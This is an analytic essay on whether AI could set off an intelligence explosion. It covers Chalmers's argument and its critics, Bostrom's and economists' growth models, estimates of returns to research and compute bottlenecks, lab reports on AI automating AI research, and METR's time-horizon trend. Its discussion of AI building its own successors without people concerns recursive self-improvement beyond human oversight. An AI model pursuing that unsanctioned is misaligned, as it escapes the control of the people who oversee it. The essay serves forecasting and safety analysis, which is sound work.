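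The weak point is the claim that "we can see that *G* is true". We can see only that *G* is true *if F is consistent*, and a system with enough arithmetic can prove that conditional statement too. To see that *G* itself is true, we would have to know that *F* is consistent. Nobody knows this for a system as complicated as a mathematician's mind, and mathematicians do sometimes contradict themselves.

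Even if Lucas were right about minds, he would also have to show that human-level performance requires the ability machines lack, and that nobody could build a device that has it. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an artificial system could then use the same processes, because AI need not be an ordinary computer. Selmer Bringsjord made the related argument in the symposium that a system limited to ordinary computation could never create one that exceeds those limits, so AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers responds that Bringsjord has not ruled out that ordinary computation covers everything from mice to Einstein, and that there is no sign that Einstein was near the top of its range.

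AI's results in mathematics don't refute Lucas, because his argument is about truths that a given formal system can't prove. If Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is valid, it is something a formal system can produce. But a valid proof would make his argument matter less in practice, because a machine would have helped to answer a question that human mathematicians, whatever special insight they have, had failed to answer for more than 160 years.

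Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith made a more recent argument in a 2022 book subtitled *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. They hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. The brain is a complex system, and they argue that mathematics cannot produce predictive models of such systems. They conclude that human-level AI, and anything beyond it, is impossible.

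Both of the main steps are open to doubt. Nobody can predict the weather in Oslo on a particular day next year, but a good simulation can still produce realistic Oslo weather. Similarly, an emulated brain would have to behave as some competent person might, not predict what a particular person will do next, which is why Chalmers asks only for approximate patterns of behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that complexity prevents even this. Arkady Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, raised a similar worry about complexity in the symposium. Chalmers answered with what he admitted were rough guesses: a century to simulate individual cells and their connections very well, another for the brain's remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

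The claim that emulation is the only route has held up less well. Developers built today's language models without emulating a brain, so each cognitive task on which a model matches skilled people shows that emulation isn't necessary for that task. Landgrebe and Smith can still reply that no collection of tasks, however long, amounts to general intelligence. Nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 proves them wrong about that, but they now have to explain why a method that has achieved this much without emulation can't achieve general intelligence.

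Someone could also deny that the brain is mechanical, and hold that something non-physical drives behaviour and cannot be copied. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this version. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

### From human level to beyond it

The argument for AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend it, and extending it will produce AI+. Most of this is true by definition, and the substantive claim is that an extendible method will produce AI.

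Some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't be improved to create greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one, because, as Chalmers observes, better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation has the same limitation, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. This leaves a gap in Chalmers's case, since emulation is his main argument for reaching human level. He suggests that emulations would help researchers find a better method, because they could be run faster, put to work together in large numbers, or altered experimentally. This is plausible, but it adds a step to the argument.

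Machine learning gives more direct support. Developers have improved their models for years by changing the algorithms and training on more data with more computing power. The method is therefore extendible, but it is less clear how easily developers can keep extending it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that models' general ability rose with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. If each tenfold increase in computing power produces the same gain, three such gains require a thousand times as much computing power.

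Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected in the symposium that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers replies that he needs only a small extension, enough to get from an average human to just past the best one. A critic would have to explain why progress should stop in that narrow range. It is possible that humans are as intelligent as anything can be, or that we can make machines as clever as ourselves but no cleverer, but either would be quite a coincidence.

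### The step that carries the weight

The gap between AI+ and AI++ is as large as the one between a mouse and a genius, so a single improvement isn't enough to cross it. Chalmers needs a long series of machines, each of which designs a better one. He relies on a *proportionality thesis* that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

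Let *G* now stand for a system's intelligence, as a positive number, and let *G*′ stand for the highest value of *G* that the system could give to a machine of its own design. Suppose that people can build a machine, AI₁, that is δ times as intelligent as they are, where δ is greater than 1. By the proportionality thesis, AI₁'s design ability *G*′ is also at least δ times ours, so AI₁ can build a machine, AI₂, that is at least δ times as intelligent as AI₁ itself. The same reasoning applies to AI₂, and so on. By mathematical induction, the *n*th machine has

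*G*(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × *G*(humans).

If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, then δ = 1.1, and the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as we are. Chalmers only needs the thesis to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence, and only for one type of system that we are able to build.

But Chalmers considers a case in which the gains shrink, with a 10% increase leading to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence still rises with every generation, but it approaches a ceiling about 21% above the starting point, so the series reaches AI+ and stays far below AI++. The two cases begin with the same 10% improvement, so seeing one machine build a slightly better one wouldn't tell us which case we were in.

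McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases converges to a limit. Chalmers answered that he had ruled this out by definition, because each machine in his series must exceed its designer's intelligence by at least a fixed amount. That keeps the argument valid, but McDermott can now say that the series will run out of machines that meet the definition, and Chalmers agrees that the premise is open to question for that reason.

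His positive evidence for proportionality is thin. He suggests that if anything the gains might grow, because small differences in design ability can have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to give us the computer, when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This shows that talented designers achieve more, but not that what they design will be proportionately better at designing, and Turing's machines could not design anything. Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher in the symposium, thought that greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design ability, according to Awret. The philosopher David Thorstad has since directed his own criticism mainly at the growth assumption.

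Chalmers wrote that the success of his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it. The thesis is partly an empirical claim about AI research, so a philosopher can't settle it by examining the word "intelligence".

### Doing without a single measure of intelligence

The formula treats intelligence as one number. Kelly would reject this, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel say it requires an arbitrary choice of scale. Chalmers anticipated the objection and shows that the argument also works if *G* measures something narrower, such as programming ability, provided that better programmers can build systems that are proportionately better at programming. Programming ability then explodes, and the argument doesn't need a definition of intelligence.

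An explosion in programming ability alone would be of limited interest, so Chalmers adds another capacity, *H*, for something people care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war. The argument requires only that every level of *H*, however high, accompanies some high enough level of *G*, so *H* can grow more slowly than *G*. He thinks this is more plausible for science than for happiness, though a brilliant designer might be able to create happy systems.

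A critic can object to this version in three ways. There may be no capacity that amplifies itself, which Chalmers calls a structural obstacle. Such a capacity may exist but correlate little with anything we care about, which he calls a correlation obstacle. Or a defeater may prevent machines that have the capacity from ever using it. The correlations between benchmark scores are relevant to the second objection, but they come from models that people trained to be good at many things. Machines that improved only their own programming ability might not show the same correlations.

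### What the symposium added

Chalmers counted about fifteen of the 26 commentaries as supporting the idea of a singularity or leaning towards it, three as mildly sceptical and seven as wholeheartedly sceptical. Only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail. The others mostly said that AI would lack something important, such as understanding or culture, without explaining why engineers couldn't add it.

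Awret reports that Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who believes that a singularity is near, argued for an explosion in speed and held that talk of an *intelligence* explosion needs a better definition of intelligence. In Hutter's thought experiment, a society of artificial minds lives in a virtual world, and the minds and their world both start to run a thousand times faster. The inhabitants would notice only that everything outside seemed much slower, and none of them would be any cleverer. People outside might not notice much either, because information that has been compressed as far as possible looks like random noise.

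Chalmers thought insiders and outsiders were both more likely to notice the explosion than Hutter allowed. Insiders could compare themselves with processes that hadn't sped up, and the explosion would probably have effects outside. But he agreed that speed and intelligence are hard to separate. A being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond us, even if humans could eventually have had all the same thoughts. He suggested distinguishing faster processing from better algorithms, then stipulating which of them counts as intelligence.

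Hutter's point affects the amplification step. If many very fast AI+ systems would be nearly as powerful as AI++, the proportionality thesis could fail and the world might still change about as much. But the gains from extra speed would need their own justification, because these systems may still have to wait for the results of slow experiments.

The economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that ordinary growth would eventually produce superintelligence without any explosion, because average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade and human culture accumulates knowledge. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds up to 90 points in 300 years, which might take people to the level of AI+ but not as far beyond present humans as humans are beyond mice.

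In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2013), the philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that the argument for superintelligence proves "both too much and too little". If superintelligence is likely, he reasons, it has probably already arisen somewhere, and superintelligent beings would run vast numbers of simulated worlds. We would then probably be living in one, and our creators would probably destroy us before we built anything that threatened them. Chalmers answers that most simulations would run unobserved, like jobs a scientist leaves on a computer overnight, and would pose little danger to whoever ran them. Even if Prinz were right, he would have found a defeater, which would not make any of the three premises false.

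### Errors that become visible

Writing the argument out makes it easier to catch a term that changes meaning partway through. Someone might reason that Claude helped to prove a theorem no human could prove, so it is more intelligent than any human, so it will design a machine more intelligent than itself. "More intelligent" refers first to ability in mathematics and then to ability in designing AI. Replacing the term with the specific ability in every line shows that the argument doesn't hold unless skill at proving theorems comes with skill at AI research, which needs evidence.

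Another mistake is to assume that a process will continue because its first few steps work. Mathematical induction is reliable only when every stage leads to the next. An audience member at Berkeley gave Chalmers a good test for this. A superteacher is a teacher trained to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and by the same reasoning there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains limit what any of them can learn. Chalmers thinks that designing AI may differ from teaching in these respects. Anyone who argues for an intelligence explosion should be able to explain the difference by describing how a better machine makes a better successor.

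People also assume that if the argument is valid, its conclusion is probably true. Suppose a reader accepts that the argument is valid and gives AI a 95% chance of arriving within centuries, AI+ a 90% chance if AI arrives, and AI++ a 40% chance if AI+ does. The chance of AI++ is then 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 34%. Becoming certain that AI will arrive would raise this only to 36%, while raising the last figure to 80% would double it to 68%. Evidence about diminishing returns, which bears on the last premise, could therefore change this reader's estimate far more than another argument about Gödel's theorem, which bears on the first.

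## Modelling whether AI could improve itself ever faster

AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and people who expect an intelligence explosion often cite this feedback loop in support. But the loop alone does little to show that an explosion will happen. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and arguably most technologies contribute to their own improvement somehow, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A similar loop forms when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. The sound dies away if each pass around the loop returns less than the one before, and grows into a howl if each pass returns more. An argument for an explosion has to show that each round of AI improvement leads to a larger one, and that this continues after researchers have made the easy improvements.

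### From Bostrom's ratio to a growth equation

In his 2014 book, Bostrom expressed the speed of progress as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

Suppose the AI does its own design work, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the optimization power. If recalcitrance, the effort needed per unit of improvement, stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the added difficulty cancels out the added effort, and intelligence grows by the same amount every year. Bostrom also considered a case where recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Doubling intelligence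 then doubles the effort and halves the effort needed per unit, so progress becomes four times as fast. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that in Bostrom's version of this case, the first doubling takes 7.5 months. After 17.9 months the system is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and its intelligence heads towards infinity as the eighteenth month ends.

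The ratio usefully separates effort from difficulty. But nobody has a unit of intelligence, so nobody can measure recalcitrance. Economists who study innovation use a similar equation, and researchers can at least estimate its terms:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ

*A* is software efficiency. If new software reaches the same performance with half the computing power, *A* has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The training needed to match it at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The left-hand side, d*A*/d*t*, is how fast *A* is rising. *R* is research input, meaning the work of human researchers and of any AI that can do the same job.

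The two exponents are easier to understand after dividing both sides by *A*, which turns the left-hand side into a percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = R^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling the research doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, the rate less than doubles because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder as software improves. If β is 1, a team of constant size improves software half as fast, in percentage terms, once the software is twice as good.

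When people do all the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI can do all of it and that the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. With units chosen so that *R* = *A*, the equation becomes

(dA/dt) ÷ A = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, software keeps improving but at a falling percentage rate.

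### Two cases and an infinite series

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each doubling adds twice as much efficiency as the one before, going from 1 to 2, then 2 to 4, then 4 to 8. Efficiency also grows 2^λ times as fast as it did at the same point in the previous doubling. So each doubling takes 2 ÷ 2^λ, or 2^(1−λ), times as long as the last.

| λ (with β = 1) | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
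|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | about 30 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | about 5.8 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient in all three cases. At λ = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take a finite time, 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years. Taken literally, the model implies that software would become infinitely efficient before the end of the eighth year.

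That can't happen, because infinitely efficient software would need no computation at all. The infinity comes from assuming that λ and β stay constant. Every task needs some minimum amount of computation, and a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. As software approached such limits, further doublings would become harder until *r* fell below 1. The size of the explosion depends on how many doublings would come before then. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance that a software-driven explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

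Economists usually cap λ at 1, since a second team can at best double the pace of the first. The λ of 1.2 exceeds that cap to keep the arithmetic simple. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *r* is still 1.2 and progress still accelerates, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 15 years instead of 7.7. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on β.

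Even if *r* is below 1, progress could speed up so much for a few years that people living through it could easily mistake it for an explosion. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every year, λ is 0.7 and β is 1, and companies then deploy enough AI researchers to multiply research input by ten. Progress immediately becomes five times as fast (10^0.7 ≈ 5). It then slows, but returns to the old rate only after efficiency has doubled almost eight times, which takes a little under four years.

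Self-amplifying progress could also go unnoticed. At λ = 1.2 the second doubling takes about ten and a half months instead of twelve, a difference that would be hard to spot in noisy data. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a related model in which progress can likewise be rapid without feeding on itself, and can start feeding on itself before anyone sees it accelerate. The paper adds that improvements shared between organisations could make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single company were.

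### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad challenges the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. His five reasons for doubting the hypothesis all concern growth, and the equation helps to show how much each one proves.

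He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims, meaning those that are improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. He thinks one such claim is that growth will keep accelerating until machines surpass us as we surpass mice. Fast growth usually slows. World population grew so quickly for much of the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 predicted it would become infinite by 2026, but its growth has since slowed. This is a good reason to distrust Bostrom's eighteen months. It is a weaker objection to the view that *r* will stay slightly above 1 for ten doublings and then fall.

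Thorstad's next argument is that good ideas become harder to find, just as the fish left in a pond are the hardest to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. In the chip industry, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, even as the industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. He argues that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem and not in whoever is working on it.

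He is right, but this shows only that β is greater than zero, and an explosion requires β to be less than λ. His chip figures imply that transistor numbers doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. By that measure, *r* was around 5. The industry had both severely diminishing returns and an *r* far above 1. Chip progress didn't explode because better chips didn't do the research of semiconductor engineers, so *R* didn't grow in proportion to *A*.

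His third argument, about bottlenecks, applies directly to this link between *R* and *A*. An algorithm's slowest part limits its speed. If engineers make nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, the whole becomes only ten times as fast. The same limit applies to a research project in which AI does nine-tenths of the work very quickly but the rest depends on people or experiments. I return to this objection below, because researchers have since tried to measure how much bottlenecks matter.

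Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits are strong reasons to doubt an explosion that needs ever better hardware. But they don't prevent a software explosion from starting, because the equation above already holds the number of chips fixed.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities engineers have been improving. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

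This is a serious problem for anyone who equates efficiency with intelligence. But the growth equation requires only more AI researchers, and greater efficiency makes it possible to run more copies of them. Suppose each doubling of efficiency adds one point to some test of ability. At λ = 1.2, the first ten points take 5.8 years and the next ten take less than a year and a half, so ability accelerates even though it grows far more slowly than efficiency. At λ = 1, ability rises by a steady one point a year. This calculation doesn't show whether twenty such points would amount to superintelligence.

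### His case against Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad thinks neither of the leading philosophical defences overcomes these doubts. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis with the example of Turing, but this comes from one moment at the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but didn't design computers.

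Bostrom's book gave five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad accepts that three of them could plausibly bring modest gains. Engineers could probably simplify a brain emulation once they had one, train a system on more text, such as the Library of Congress, or run it on better hardware. Each would help for a while, but none would obviously lead to superintelligence. Bostrom's other two reasons are that one clever software insight might be enough, and that a system might cross a threshold of general reasoning and then improve rapidly. Thorstad replies that these restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

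His most damaging criticism concerns the model that reaches infinity in eighteen months. Bostrom supposed that a system's capacity doubles every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which he said would roughly match Moore's law and advances in software. In the growth equation, exponential progress from constant effort means that β is zero and research never gets harder. But the chip figures show that effort was not constant, and capacity isn't intelligence in any case. Bostrom's argument for his fastest scenario therefore fails, though *r* is still unknown and could yet turn out not to be low.

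Thorstad argues that defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis have to produce strong evidence about growth rates and haven't done so. He does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible. His criticism was fair to the philosophical literature, and the studies below are attempts to supply the evidence.

### Estimating r

If software efficiency grows at a steady rate, then R^λ ÷ A^β must be constant, so R^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. This means *r* equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *R*. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from history by comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast research effort grew.

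Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from such comparisons that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compared their range with his own estimate and those of Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
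|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several kinds of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are a little above 1. Most of the ranges span 1, and none lies entirely below it. This evidence therefore doesn't justify either Thorstad's confidence that growth will slow or confidence in an explosion.

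The numerator is the least certain part of *r*. According to Cunningham and colleagues, published estimates of how much more efficient AI software becomes each year range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. They differ partly because some cover only the initial training on text and others cover everything. If research input triples every year, the lowest estimate implies an *r* of about 0.4 and the highest about 2.1.

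Many estimates count only people in the denominator, but laboratories also bought far more computing power for their experiments over the same period. If half of the benefit came from those chips, doubling the researchers alone would achieve only half as much. With a fixed number of chips, an *r* of 1.2 would therefore fall to 0.6.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers and computing power can replace each other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is high, a laboratory with plenty of researchers can manage with fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better. Doubling the number of researchers without running more experiments produces no extra progress if σ is zero.

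The condition for an explosion depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, computing power doesn't hold research back for long, and an explosion happens if λ is greater than β, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, more researchers help less, and the condition becomes stricter. With computing power contributing a share γ of research effort, (1 − γ)λ must be greater than β.
- If σ is below 1, fixed computing power puts a ceiling on research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires β to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

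Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Wages rose relative to the price of computing over that period. If companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, then computing can easily substitute for labour. The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which is easily high enough to allow an intelligence explosion.

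The next estimate allowed for the possibility that a bigger frontier model needs bigger experiments. A test that was useful for GPT-2 may reveal little about a model trained with thousands of times more computing power. The estimate therefore replaced research computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. The price of computing fell, but the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing.

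The same companies and years support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their robustness checks qualitatively similar. In the frontier version, σ does stay close to zero or below it throughout, but the baseline estimate is less stable. Calculating computing prices differently lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the boundary at 1.

The data are also weak where the two versions differ. The authors had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. They warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much, and nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it has.

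A company could avoid the bottleneck if small experiments were a reliable guide to large models. If a test at a thousandth of the full scale is good enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. A fixed advantage like this speeds up research but still leaves a limit on its speed. AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating from small tests would keep raising that limit. Eth and Davidson considered the same bottleneck, along with the months it takes to train a model from scratch, and concluded that there are possible workarounds, such as better algorithms that reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs.

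Computing power can also limit progress in a second way. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham's group discusses, found that algorithmic improvements have helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case, a new algorithm might be useless until someone has enough chips to exploit it. AI researchers could then produce many excellent ideas, but a company with a fixed number of chips would gain nothing from most of them.

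### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The simple equation also assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, of the AI governance institute GovAI, objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his own model, research consists of many tasks that all need doing. AI can improve in capability, by learning to do more of the tasks, or in efficiency, by doing more work per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do.

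In this model, an explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but progress is still limited by how fast people finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the amount of AI labour never grows. Each requirement has its own version of *r*, and whether an explosion happens depends on the lower one.

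The efficiency value is the 1.07 in the table. For capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. He assumes that a model can do every research task up to its time horizon but none that are longer, and that research tasks have the same mix of lengths as the tasks in METR's test. Each doubling of the horizon would then automate about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives a capability value of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

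Those assumptions are generous, since a research project is more than a set of timed exercises, and people may have to do some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. At the low end of Tadepalli's range for the spread of task lengths, each doubling would automate only about 30% of the remaining work.

Tadepalli then drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and an explosion followed in 49% of the draws. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, which is where Whitfill and Wu found the worst bottleneck. A reader who takes their frontier estimate seriously should give a figure below 49%.

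The most useful result is that the rate of efficiency progress is the most important input to measure. Learning it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### How strong is the loop now?

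Cunningham and colleagues, who include researchers at METR and several universities, ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, rather than what would happen after full automation. They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Based on how scores have risen with computing power, doubling software efficiency should raise a model's score by about 4.5 points. They take *r* to be about 1, with efficiency and research input both tripling each year. The loop can then sustain itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which they calculate requires a 15% increase per point.

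They estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Nobody had then shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed experienced programmers down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model at an unreleased scale, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, while 15% a point would have produced a more than ninefold gain.

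The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, so the true gain was probably further below the threshold. But that gain is an average over more than a year, so the current gain could be higher, and they think the gain per point is increasing. The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the same formula requires a gain of only about 7% per point, and the loop would already meet the threshold. At the lowest estimate, it requires about 40%.

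The loop could also exceed the threshold for a while and then stall. Suppose a training process has two parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that part's computing use to zero, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind because AI helps most where results are easy to check. AI might therefore improve ever faster at optimising code but slowly at work that is harder to score.

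### What the laboratories report

Most of the direct evidence on AI doing AI research comes from companies that sell AI, and outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than its human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Technical workers in a METR survey, which was not limited to one company, estimated their own productivity gain at between 1.4 and 2 times.

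These figures mostly describe inputs or intermediate steps. More lines of code don't necessarily mean better algorithms, and a hundredfold rise from a tiny share may still leave a small share. The companies' own tests of AI research skills show mixed results. Models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they rarely succeed at complex debugging.

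Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI performs. It sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the time people spend on it, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated it. According to Tadepalli, it published only the totals, without the list of tasks or the individual ratings. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. If AI did this 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. AI presumably speeds up some of the remaining work too, but the 26% figure doesn't measure by how much.

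Even fully automating AI research would not guarantee that progress speeds up. Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI system able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. In 1965, Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from the existence of such a machine. In the growth equation, however, full automation makes *R* rise with *A*, but whether progress then speeds up or slows down still depends on *r* and on the supply of experiments.

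Laboratories could test this directly by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI workers instead of people to reduce the cost. A survey would be cheaper still. A laboratory could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same chips, twice the chips and the same researchers, or twice both. If they said that extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips, Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate would look more credible, and a software-only explosion less so.

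## Extrapolating from measured progress

Forecasters can also set the feedback loop aside and extrapolate the measured trend in AI capabilities. Most of them use METR's time horizon or Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The time horizon is better known. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites a Google DeepMind engineer who described METR's graph of time horizons as many people's introduction to the case for taking AI seriously. How far the trend can be trusted depends on how METR and Epoch AI construct their measures.

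### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and software marks the results. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a curve for each model that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. If *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

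p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 80% where (t/h)^k equals one quarter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a *k* of about 0.6, which is a shallow curve. Taken literally, it would put 99% reliability at tasks of about 20 seconds, though METR warns that it would need many more very short tasks to measure that accurately.

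A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The success rate is also an average, so a model with a two-hour horizon can have very different chances on different two-hour tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares them to what a new hire or freelancer could do. An experienced team member might be much quicker.

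*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. On the new suite, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) 214 minutes. The doubling time since 2019 was still about 196 days, but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, above which METR considers the suite unreliable.

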